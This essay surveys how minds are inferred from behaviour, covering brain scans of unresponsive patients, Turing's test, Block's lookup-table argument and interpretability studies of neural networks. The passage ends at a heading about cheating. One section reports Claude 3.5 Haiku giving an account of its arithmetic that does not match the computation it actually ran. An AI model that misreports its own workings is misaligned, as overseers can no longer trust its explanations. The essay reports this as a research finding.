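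In 2006 Owen and his colleagues described a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state since a traffic accident five months earlier. They asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking through her house, for 30 seconds at a time, while they scanned her brain with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. Imagining tennis activated an area involved in planning movements, while imagining the house activated areas involved in navigation. The activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of 12 healthy volunteers doing the same tasks.

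Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically. In *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) replied that automatic responses to words normally last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The woman's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the cue to rest, and occurred in areas used for imagining. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity.

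The duration of the woman's response is a better argument than the control, which used only one volunteer. The critics had also wanted proof that such activity never occurs without the corresponding mental act. Owen and colleagues objected that proving this would take an infinite number of experiments.

In 2010 researchers reported that a man with the same diagnosis had answered yes-or-no questions in a scanner by imagining one kind of thing for "yes" and another for "no". An automatic reaction to words explains this poorly, because the questions did not name the imagery needed for the correct answer.

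### What the scans find and what they miss

*Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024) is the largest study of such patients. Six centres in several countries collected data on 353 adults between 2006 and 2023. Each patient had a standard bedside examination and, within a week of it, a test with fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity through the scalp) or both. During the brain tests, patients were asked to perform tasks such as imagining opening and closing a hand. The bedside examiners did not know the brain test results.

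| Result at the bedside | Patients | Brain response to commands | No brain response detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible response to commands | 241 | 60 (25%) | 181 (75%) |
| Visible response to commands or intelligible speech | 112 | 43 (38%) | 69 (62%) |

The top row shows that about a quarter of the patients who seemed unable to follow commands did so in their brain activity, a condition Bodien and colleagues call cognitive motor dissociation. Some of the patients were in a coma or vegetative state. Others were minimally conscious, which means they showed signs of awareness, such as following an object with their eyes, but did not respond to commands. *Can she hear me?* applies the figure of up to one in four to patients diagnosed as unresponsive but awake, another name for the vegetative state. Bodien and colleagues' percentages imply about one in five for coma and vegetative state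 together, and one in three for minimally conscious patients.

Neither figure is a reliable estimate for patients in general. The share detected ranged from 2% to 45% across centres, which used different tasks and recruited patients in different ways. Many patients had survived for months and had access to a specialised research hospital. But only about a third of patients had both kinds of brain test, and giving everyone both might have detected more cases.

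The bottom row shows how often the brain tests missed patients who responded visibly. The tests sometimes miss healthy people too. When the centres tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy volunteers, they detected a response in 70–100% of them. Bodien and colleagues give several reasons for missed responses. The patient has to keep up the mental task for minutes, which demands more memory and attention than moving a hand once. Awareness after a brain injury can come and go. The analysis also used strict criteria to avoid false alarms, which made it more likely to miss weak responses.

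How much a negative result should change a doctor's opinion depends on how often the test misses people who have the ability. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a patient can follow commands. Let *s* be the probability that the test detects a patient who can, and *f* the probability that it gives a false alarm for one who cannot. After a negative result, the probability that the patient can follow commands is:

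*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose that 400 of 1,000 patients can follow commands, so *p* is 40%. If *s* is 38%, the rate among the visibly responsive patients, and *f* is an assumed 5%, the test will detect 152 of the 400 and miss 248. It will also give false positives for 30 of the other 600 patients and correct negatives for 570.

Of the 182 patients with a positive result, 152 can follow commands, so a positive result raises the probability that a patient can do so from 40% to 84%. Of the 818 with a negative result, 248 can, so a negative result lowers the probability only to 30%. If the test detected 95% of patients with the ability, a negative result would lower the probability to about 3%.

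The figure of 38% may not apply to patients who show no visible response, since their injuries may differ. Some of the 69 visibly responsive patients may be able to squeeze a hand when asked but unable to imagine anything for minutes at a time, so the test did not necessarily miss an ability in all of them. For these patients, the result would be correct about sustained imagery but wrong about following commands, so anyone interpreting it has to say which ability they mean.

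### Equal conditions for unlike minds

Firestone argues that a fair comparison between species or systems must account for the constraints on each one's performance. Infants who drop their toys may know that things fall but lack the hand control to keep hold of them. Psychologists therefore showed infants objects that seemed to float. The infants looked longer at these than at supported objects, which suggests surprise.

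Removing a constraint can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts are unsuitable. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This is better evidence of a difference in competence than chimpanzees' failure to speak, although Nim was only one animal.

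Firestone wants researchers to treat computer vision in the same way, and describes three methods:

- They can give the machine a human limitation. Researchers can alter a picture very slightly so that an image-recognition network mistakes a cat for a dog, while people see no change. One group put a model of the human retina in front of the networks and again looked for changes that would fool them. The changes they found made the cat look more like a dog to people too, at least at a glance.
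- They can give people a machine's limitation. Some networks label what looks like a meaningless pattern as a crossword puzzle, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When people had to choose from such a list, they agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- They can adapt the task to each. People recognise an object from a small part of a picture until the part reaches a critical size, when their accuracy suddenly collapses. Networks seemed to get worse only gradually, but researchers had selected the parts by testing people. With parts selected by testing networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed suddenly as well.

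Some differences between machines and people remained when the comparison was fair. Nine networks of the kind then common in computer vision did little better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, although they learned to judge whether shapes were touching. Firestone regards this as a deeper difference between those networks and people. The human side of a comparison needs checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics examine a machine's performance closely but pay little attention to how researchers select and score the human performance used for comparison.

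Researchers who adjust a test to help a subject must be careful not to supply the answer. Letting Hans see his questioner could have seemed a reasonable concession to a nervous horse. His supporters could have blamed uncomfortable blinders for his failures when he couldn't see the questioner. Pfungst could answer this objection because he had also tested Hans in the blinders with the questioner in view, and the horse was nearly always right.

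## Whether the right behaviour is enough to show intelligence

Pfungst exposed Clever Hans by finding conditions in which the horse failed. Suppose a machine never failed, and gave a sensible answer to everything anyone typed. Philosophers disagree about whether it would have to be intelligent, in the sense of being able to think or reason at all.

### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with one about a game, because he thought that defining the words by how people use them would turn the matter into an opinion poll. In the game, a man and a woman sit out of sight and exchange typed messages with an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question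 is whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before.

Because the game is typed, the interrogator can't judge by voice or appearance, but can ask about almost anything. Turing's sample questions include an addition and a chess problem. He compared the game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". An examiner might ask a student who wrote a sonnet why it compares someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day.

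People often overestimate what Turing claimed for the imitation game. He accepted that a machine might lose because it thought very differently from us, so losing would not show that it could not think. He also said that consciousness remained mysterious, but did not believe anyone had to solve the mystery before answering his question.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a billion binary digits of storage (about 125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. The neurobiologist Giorgio Gilestro cites two relevant experiments in *The Mimicry Trap* (2026). In 2024, participants judged the language model GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time. In a later study using Turing's three-party game, participants picked a suitably instructed GPT-4.5 as the human more often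 than chance. The forecast was therefore about right, except that it took 25 years longer and far more storage than Turing expected.

### A machine with every answer in a table

The best-known argument that the right behaviour would not be enough to show intelligence is in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the American philosopher Ned Block. In a chapter published later, Block describes Turing as proposing a behaviourist definition of intelligence, one that refers only to what a system does. Turing declined to define intelligence, but others have treated his test as a definition.

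Block first makes the definition as strong as he can. One weakness is that it relies on a human judge, and people are easy to fool. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program, ELIZA, that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", the program returned a question about what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore drops the judge and supposes that someone has defined a "sensible" reply.

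He also defines intelligence by what a system *can* do, since a paralysed person, or someone pretending to be stupid, may be intelligent without showing it. On the improved definition, intelligence in conversation is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks whatever. His argument against it runs as follows:

1. If the definition is right, anything with this capacity is intelligent.
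2. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. A large team with enough time could in principle list all those in which one side's replies are sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a remark, it finds the conversations that begin that way, picks one and types the next line. After the interrogator's second remark it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. It would always reply sensibly.
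4. This machine would have no intelligence of its own, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.
5. The capacity is therefore not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

Some readers object that the intelligence of any machine would then belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine able to learn and solve problems would find answers its makers had never thought of. By contrast, if the table machine produces a clever pun, someone on the team has already thought of it.

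Another objection is that Block has changed the meaning of "intelligent". He answers with the example of a chess player, Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each one's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. People who learned of the trick would stop regarding his moves as evidence of his intelligence without changing what they mean by "intelligent", because the ordinary concept already allows that performance can mislead.

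Block allows that intelligent beings may work differently from people. He imagines Martians who behave like us but whose minds process information differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His argument excludes at least one kind of mechanism, the table machine's, but leaves room for many others. He admits that he cannot say exactly what that machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" in how it processes information.

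Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, holds instead that having a belief, or any other cognitive property, consists in having the right relations between inputs and outputs at the brain's surface. He imagines a computer that controls a human body by looking up each pattern of sensory signals in a spreadsheet. The matching row gives the signals to send to the muscles and the number of the next spreadsheet to open. On his view, if the spreadsheets reproduced all of the person's input-output relations, the computer would believe whatever the person had believed.

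The dispute is therefore over Block's fourth premise. The premise is strongly intuitive, because searching through a list hardly seems like thinking. But Block does not derive it from a theory of intelligence, and someone who accepts Pelczar's theory has a reason to distrust the intuition.

### How large the table would have to be

Suppose the interrogator has only 1,000 possible remarks to choose from at each turn. The machine needs a reply for every sequence of remarks it might receive, so each extra turn multiplies the number by 1,000:

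| Turn | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Replies needed for that turn** | 10³ | 10⁶ | 10¹⁵ | 10³⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

If an interrogator can choose from 1,000 remarks at each turn, a lookup table for a 20-turn conversation needs about 10⁶⁰ entries. The Earth contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms, so even at one atom per entry the table would need the material of about ten billion Earths. A real interrogator could choose from far more than 1,000 remarks.

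Gilestro concludes that any machine that could be built and that passed a demanding enough test must be doing something more interesting than looking up replies. His example is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model of about 140 gigabytes. Its training text took up at least 4,000 to 15,000 gigabytes, so the model cannot contain a full copy. The difference in size does not show that the model understands anything, because ordinary file compression also saves space. It also does not rule out that the model has memorised particular passages, including the answers to some test questions.

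Block answers the problem of size by saying that his point is about the concept of intelligence. A definition has to hold in every possible case, so an imaginary machine can be a counterexample even if nobody could build it.

Both sides can be right, because they answer different questions. Block asks what intelligence is, while Gilestro's point about size concerns what behaviour is evidence for. If Jones played evenly against a grandmaster, with no other game in progress, that would be strong evidence that he was good at chess. The trick with two boards would still show that being good at chess takes more than making good moves.

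### When it is unfair to discount a performance

*The Mimicry Trap* is a strong recent defence of performance as evidence of intelligence. Gilestro, who studies insect brains, defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, especially new ones, through flexible and appropriate behaviour. He argues that biologists already credit animals with intelligence on this basis.

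Octopuses are considered intelligent because they solve unfamiliar problems. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools and use one tool to fetch another, which sceptics at first attributed to instinct or conditioning. In a 2017 experiment, bumblebees watched a demonstrator roll a ball to a target for a sugar reward. When tested alone, they rolled the nearest ball, even though the demonstrator had used a more distant one. They had apparently learned the goal rather than just copying the movements.

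Gilestro argues that the same kind of behaviour should count as evidence, though not as proof, when a machine produces it. What he calls the mimicry trap begins with a conviction that some kind of being cannot have an ability. When the being seems to display it, the sceptic calls the display imitation, so that no performance could ever count. He offers seven tests for this:

| Test | Warning sign | How much it shows |
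|---|---|---|
| Falsifiability | No result would change the sceptic's mind | Enough by itself |
| Invisible absence | The system supposedly lacks an essence that nobody can observe | Enough by itself |
| Ontological precedence | The verdict follows from what the system is, whatever it does | Enough by itself |
| Consistency | The sceptic does not hold people to the same standard | Only as part of a pattern |
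| Goal-post | The criteria change after a system meets them | Only as part of a pattern |
| Mechanism | The sceptic objects to how the system works and ignores what it achieves | Only as part of a pattern |
| Contamination | Training counts against a machine, but education does not count against a person | Only as part of a pattern |

Gilestro's historical example is Phillis Wheatley, an enslaved African woman in Boston whose poems many white readers did not believe she could have written. In 1772 eighteen prominent citizens questioned her and confirmed that she had written them. Thomas Jefferson still denied that she was a poet, and Gilestro asks what poem could have changed Jefferson's mind. Gilestro stresses that he is comparing the form of the arguments, not the wrongs done to enslaved people with anything that happens to machines.

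Among present-day arguments, he criticises the philosopher Luciano Floridi's claim that language models have no intelligence because intelligence requires handling meanings and the models handle only the form of a text. The conclusion follows from the premises, but no experiment can count for or against the second premise unless Floridi says what a model would do differently if it handled meanings.

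Gilestro asks sceptics to name a testable criterion, apply it equally to people and animals, and fix it before the results are known. He accepts that a sceptic can meet these conditions and still doubt, for instance, that a model's words are properly connected to the things they refer to.

### Weighing behaviour and mechanism together

Gilestro also criticises Turing's test for leaving out mechanism. Critics can then ignore how a system works when its behaviour is impressive, and bring it up when they want to deny that the system is intelligent. He proposes to let both kinds of evidence count through Bayes' rule:

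P(*I* | *B*, *M*) ∝ P(*B*, *M* | *I*) × P(*I*)

*I* is the hypothesis that the system is intelligent, *B* is the evidence from its behaviour, and *M* is the evidence about its mechanism. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of *I* by how well *I* predicts the evidence. The result has to be compared with the same calculation for rival hypotheses.

Suppose a machine either works out its answers or retrieves stored ones, and an investigator gives the first possibility a 20% chance (all figures here are invented). The machine then solves a set of new problems. If this is three times as likely for a machine that works out its answers as for one that retrieves them, the probability that it works them out rises to 43%. The investigator then looks inside. If there is a general procedure, and finding one is eight times as likely in a machine that works out its answers, the probability rises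 from 43% to 86%. If there are instead copies of the answers, and finding them is ten times as likely in a machine that retrieves them, the probability falls from 43% to 7%.

The calculation also shows that no evidence can change the probability that a system has an unobservable essence if the system's behaviour and internal workings would be the same without it. The essence is unidentifiable, like the drug's separate rates of loss when only blood samples are available.

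Block's objection to the table machine is different, since anyone who opened the machine would find the table. He and Gilestro could therefore agree about most real machines, but they would disagree about a complete table that worked in every environment. Under Gilestro's definition, mechanism matters because it helps to predict what a system will do in untested situations, while Block thinks it matters even when there is nothing left to predict.

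### Ancestry and training as reasons for doubt

Ancestry is one of two differences between animals and machines that might justify treating the same performance differently. Gilestro quotes Frans de Waal's rule that if two related species act alike in similar circumstances, their motives are probably alike. The rule gives good support for comparing people with chimpanzees, because both inherited much of their brain structure from the same ancestor, but it does not apply to machines.

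Shared ancestry also gives little support for comparing people with octopuses or bees, whose last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago. Biologists who credit these animals with intelligence must be relying mainly on performance, as Gilestro says. A machine's lack of shared ancestry can reasonably lower the starting probability that it is intelligent. But if that lack rules out intelligence whatever the machine does, the argument fails Gilestro's test of ontological precedence, because a machine cannot change its ancestry.

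The other difference is training, which gives a stronger reason for doubt. A language model may have read many solutions to problems like the one in the test, which makes a correct answer more likely even if it cannot solve such problems independently. If so, the same score is weaker evidence of intelligence in the model than in an octopus, which has not learned to open a jar from descriptions of people doing it.

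Gilestro accepts that a system's history is evidence. He imagines the same language model arriving on an alien probe, with nothing known about how it was made, and expects that many people would then rate its intelligence more highly. He objects to people who treat training as a reason to dismiss every result. An objection about training can meet his three conditions, since it predicts that performance will fall on problems unlike those in the training text. He cites a mathematics system that researchers ran on 700 open problems in 2026. It produced apparently new solutions to five of them, and mathematicians checked these solutions. Memory is a poor explanation for the five solutions, though they do not show how the system would do on other kinds of task.

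The tests also need to apply to people who believe in machine intelligence. Someone who explains away every failure as a quirk of the machine's design is as hard to refute as Jefferson. Gilestro partly addresses this by asking which failures should lower our estimate of a system.

### Does acting like an agent require being built like one?

Ruling out a giant table does not show what a capable machine contains instead. In 2022 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth posed a version of this problem for agents, systems that steer the world towards particular outcomes. He asked whether a system that does this reliably, even for distant parts of the world and despite disturbances, must contain a model of the world and a process that searches for plans. This matters to safety researchers because many arguments about dangerous AI assume that a system has this structure.

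In 2024 Alex Altair and a small team sketched what a theorem might look like. They imagine running every possible program in a range of environments and keeping those that perform well enough and are short enough. Each program would have a score for agent-like structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hoped-for result is:

structure ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*)

Here *t* is the program's running time, δ is its shortfall from ideal performance, and *n* is the maximum program length. If ε approached zero as *t* increased and δ decreased, excellent performance by a program of limited size would guarantee an agent-like structure.

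The limit on size is meant to exclude lookup tables. If a program receives one of two signals at each step, a table covering 20 steps needs about 2 million rows, and one covering 100 steps needs about 2.5 × 10³⁰. A table of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, whereas a program that adds digit by digit takes a few lines. If the limit is too strict, however, it will exclude the agents as well.

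The range of environments matters because a simple trick may work everywhere in a narrow range. A program that always follows the left-hand wall can get through any loop-free maze without a map or plan. Adding a task that requires repeating the last number seen would exclude programs without memory. But a program with memory might still react to events without planning.

Only the easy parts have been established so far. A large enough lookup table can match any program for a limited time, and a limit on size rules out such tables once the runs are long enough. Nobody in this work has shown that the remaining programs must be agents. Altair did not call this idea a conjecture, because he had no exact definition of agent-like structure.

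One possible counterexample is a program that repeatedly adjusts a plan against fresh guesses about the world, without ever storing a settled model of it. It should arrive at the same plan as a program with separate modelling and planning parts, though it would generally need more computation. Natural selection is another possible counterexample, since it produces organisms well suited to their surroundings but has no obvious model or planner. A successful theorem would have to exclude such cases or explain why they count as agents after all.

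### Consciousness is a separate question

A system might be intelligent without being conscious (having experiences or feelings), so Gilestro limits his argument to intelligence. Pelczar also separates intelligence from consciousness. He identifies cognitive properties with relations between inputs and outputs, but holds only that the laws of nature link those relations to conscious experience.

Conversation is weaker evidence of consciousness than of intelligence when a machine has learned from human writing. A machine that solves a new problem must have some means of solving it. But it could write "I am afraid" whether or not it felt anything, because its training text is full of examples from which it can learn when people write such things. The same weakness applies to the conversations that led the Google engineer Blake Lemoine to conclude in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA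 was sentient, or able to feel.

The weakness does not apply to the patients who imagined playing tennis in a brain scanner, because they had human brains and their brain activity matched that of healthy volunteers known to be conscious.

Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) similarly warn, in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, that humanlike behaviour in language models may need a different explanation from the same behaviour in people. They combined 13 views of what consciousness requires with experts' judgements on 206 possible indicators, ranging from performance on visual puzzles to whether a system is made of carbon compounds. The evidence counted against consciousness in 2024 language models, but not decisively, and much less strongly than it did for ELIZA. Under some of the 13 views, the evidence favoured consciousness in the models.

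Shiller and colleagues urge particular caution about the probabilities, which depend on a small survey of experts and on views that may all be wrong. The comparison between systems is still informative. Chickens cannot describe their experiences, yet the evidence strongly favoured their being conscious.

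## AI systems that score alike and work differently

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, engineers compare its output for a given input with the output they want, and calculate how a slight change in each weight would alter the error. They then adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat the process thousands or millions of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. The error depends only on the outputs, so two sets of weights that produce the same outputs score equally well, even if they involve different calculations. Engineers often add a penalty for large weights, which favours some methods of calculation over others, but they do not specify the method. Similarly, selection for how far a fish's jaw turns does not specify the jaw's shape.

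### The ascription fallacy

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring human-like processing from human-level results and then explaining the machine's outputs with theories about people. Its main example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B further on over ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments. Centaur predicts participants' choices well, and Binz and colleagues presented it as a candidate for a unified theory of cognition.

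Da Pelo and colleagues object that Centaur was trained to match human choices. Close agreement shows that the training worked, but many mechanisms could have produced it. Binz and colleagues also reported that Centaur's internal activity became more like human brain activity after training. Da Pelo and colleagues reply that this could happen simply because the model and the people were doing the same tasks.

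They also tested other language models on a standard experiment in which people make pairs of choices to earn rewards. With only a description of the task and no special training on it, these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, in some cases with no statistically significant difference. A good fit therefore does not require Centaur's training. This is weaker evidence about mechanism, because the other systems were also large language models and may work much as Centaur does. Calling the inference a fallacy also does not show that its conclusion is false.

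### Shortcuts

A network can get the right answers by using a shortcut, a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the training data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported on networks that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays. The networks could tell from an image which hospital it came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so the hospital was a useful clue. Like Clever Hans, the networks often did worse when the cue was unavailable, in this case on X-rays from hospitals outside the training data.

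Language models may have similar weaknesses. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which some models did worse on a popular set of school mathematics problems when researchers changed only the numbers. A model that had learned a general method for these problems should have done about as well with different numbers, provided the arithmetic was no harder.

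### Two ways to add on a clock

Modular addition is addition that wraps round, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 is 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small networks to do modular addition with the numbers from 0 to 112, where sums wrap round to 0 at 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing.

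The networks soon gave the right answer for every training pair but did badly on pairs they had not seen. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. The networks had switched from memorised answers to a general method that also worked on new pairs, but their score on the training pairs was perfect before and after the switch.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the general method from the network's weights and internal activity. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds the angles. It represents an angle by two coordinates, its cosine and sine. On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°:

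10 → (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87)

3 → (cos 90°, sin 90°) = (0, 1)

The standard formulas for adding angles then give:

cosine of the sum = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sine of the sum = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

This point is at 30°, so the answer is 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five circles at once, with the numbers spaced differently on each, and combined the results. When they removed the components for these five circles from its calculations, accuracy fell to chance. Removing all the other components slightly improved performance.

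Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported a different method in networks of a slightly different design. Attention, the component that sets how much each input counts, was adjustable in the "clock" networks but fixed in these. The networks with fixed attention seemed to find the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For 10 and 3 the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), which is at an angle of 15° from the centre. Doubling this angle gives 30°, so the answer is again 1. Zhong and colleagues called this the "pizza" method because the answer depends on which slice of the circle contains the midpoint.

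With a single circle, the pizza method fails when two numbers are opposite each other, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have the same midpoint but different answers. A network can compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one need not be opposite on another.

Both kinds of network added new pairs of numbers from 0 to 58 with 100% accuracy, but the difference between them affected how strongly they favoured the right answer. In the pizza network, this depended on how far apart the two numbers were. When Zhong and colleagues restricted each network to three circles, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%, while the clock network's stayed at 100%.

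In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the clock and pizza methods are two versions of one abstract procedure, which resembles finding a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11. In the networks, each circle narrows the answer to a group of likely candidates, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common.

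Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further, concluding that the clock method "does not occur naturally in practice". They analysed hundreds of trained networks and examined the clock and pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both contained the midpoint pattern. Both responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the pizza method alone. The argument relies on a simplified model of how individual neurons respond. That model fits these networks well, but the argument covers only modular addition.

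*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still uses the clock description, in which these networks add by combining rotations on a circle. It also describes an apparent difference that came from the method of analysis. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use a much messier procedure than those trained on addition, but a more suitable mathematical analysis showed that they convert multiplication into addition. Whether two networks count as working differently therefore depends partly on the level of description, because one procedure in Marr's sense can have several physical realisations.

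### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar and colleagues compared two networks whose pictures of a skull look identical. Each network takes the position of a point in the picture and gives its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues gave the second network the same layout but random starting weights, then trained it by gradient descent to copy the first network's colours.

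For networks this simple, researchers can also display each neuron's activity as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared early and persisted through the later layers. Different neurons corresponded to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The other network had irregular patterns, and the left and right sides matched only in the final layer.

Kumar and colleagues then changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, changing one weight opened or closed the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink. In the other network, changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The published examples were chosen to show both networks at their best, but Kumar and colleagues also released the full set.

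The picture already shows the output for every position, so no new input could reveal the difference. The difference appeared only when someone altered the networks themselves, and it might also affect what they can learn next. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that networks organised like the bred one retain what they have learned better when researchers train them on something new.

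Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same kind of disorder, with separate mechanisms for one skill and unrelated skills tangled together. They do not claim that gradient descent always produces it. The cause may be training towards a single fixed goal. In earlier work, networks evolved by Picbreeder's method to match a chosen picture had more neurons and connections than those visitors had bred without that goal.

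The evidence from language models is thinner. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. The model may have used different methods for office supplies and animals, but one example of each is not enough to establish this. GPT-4 did not make the mistake. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it might have acquired a single general method or still have several methods that now cover more cases.

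### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits had learned the physics behind them. They trained the network on 10 million simulated sequences of positions, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position.

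The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also describe orbits very accurately, but Isaac Newton later explained them by a law of gravity that applies to much else. For a planet of mass *m*₁ at distance *r* from a sun of mass *m*₂, the law is:

force ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

Vafa and colleagues trained the network further to predict this force, using 1% of the true values for our own solar system as examples. It predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. Three of the five did not include distance. For a comparison model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found the correct law every time.

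The network predicted orbits in new solar systems well without having learned Newton's law, but not having learned it hurt the network's performance when the task changed. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules that worked for particular sets of data.

The comparison model received the masses, while the network had to infer them from the positions. This put the network at a disadvantage, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path around a much heavier sun hardly does. The disadvantage may explain some of the errors, but it doesn't explain well why the formulas left out distance, which the network could have calculated from the positions. The test is also indirect, because it shows how the network behaves after further training, not how it originally predicted orbits.

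### A language model's account of its own arithmetic

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two calculations running in parallel. One estimated the total at about 92, and the other determined that the last digit must be 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

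When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. This explanation is an output, just like the answer to the sum, and the model could have learned it from people's explanations in its training text, whatever method it used itself. Researchers need an independent reason to think that a self-report matches the computation before they can use it as evidence of a mechanism.

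Both methods give 95, so the mismatch did not affect the answer. A wrong answer might not reveal the method either. If the estimate were 88, for example, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the result of forgetting to carry the 1.

Kumar and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, but another model, Llama-3.1-8B, seems to have a more general mechanism, at least for addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research showing that this model used the same circuitry for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August.

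### Networks that keep track of a board

Studies of board games provide the best-known evidence that a network trained only to predict can form a structured internal model. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, in which players place discs and turn over their opponent's. The network received no description of the rules or the board, but it learned to produce legal moves.

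Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small program, to work out the position of the discs from the network's internal activity, and it could recover the whole board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a sufficiently complex probe might work out the board for itself rather than read it from the network. But when the researchers changed the internal activity to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board, so its internal record was affecting the moves it predicted.

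Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe was enough if it labelled discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. In 2024 Adam Karvonen reported similar findings for a network trained on chess games. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the Othello work to seven language models and matched their internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy.

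A network that represents the board internally has not necessarily learned the rules as a person would. Kumar and colleagues describe research that found many narrow rules inside the Othello network. One applied only when a player had just moved to a particular square and two neighbouring squares were occupied. Many such rules together can track the board accurately in familiar positions, but they may fail in an unusual one.

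Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello, using several types of network. When they trained the networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. They seemed to have retained mainly what they needed to choose a move. This made little difference when the task was to produce legal moves in new games, but it mattered more for new questions about the board, such as which player had more discs. Networks that relied more on the true board when learning new tasks tended to do better on these questions.

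These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, whose experiment showed that an internal record of the board can guide a network's moves. A network that learns to play does not necessarily learn to use that record to answer a different question.

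## What behavioural tests of AI systems can support

Networks that work differently can get the same score on a test, and one model's score on the same tasks can vary widely. The people who run a test decide what counts as success, what software connects the model to the tasks, and which tasks to include, and in 2026 each of these choices changed a prominent result.

### Whether cheating counts as success

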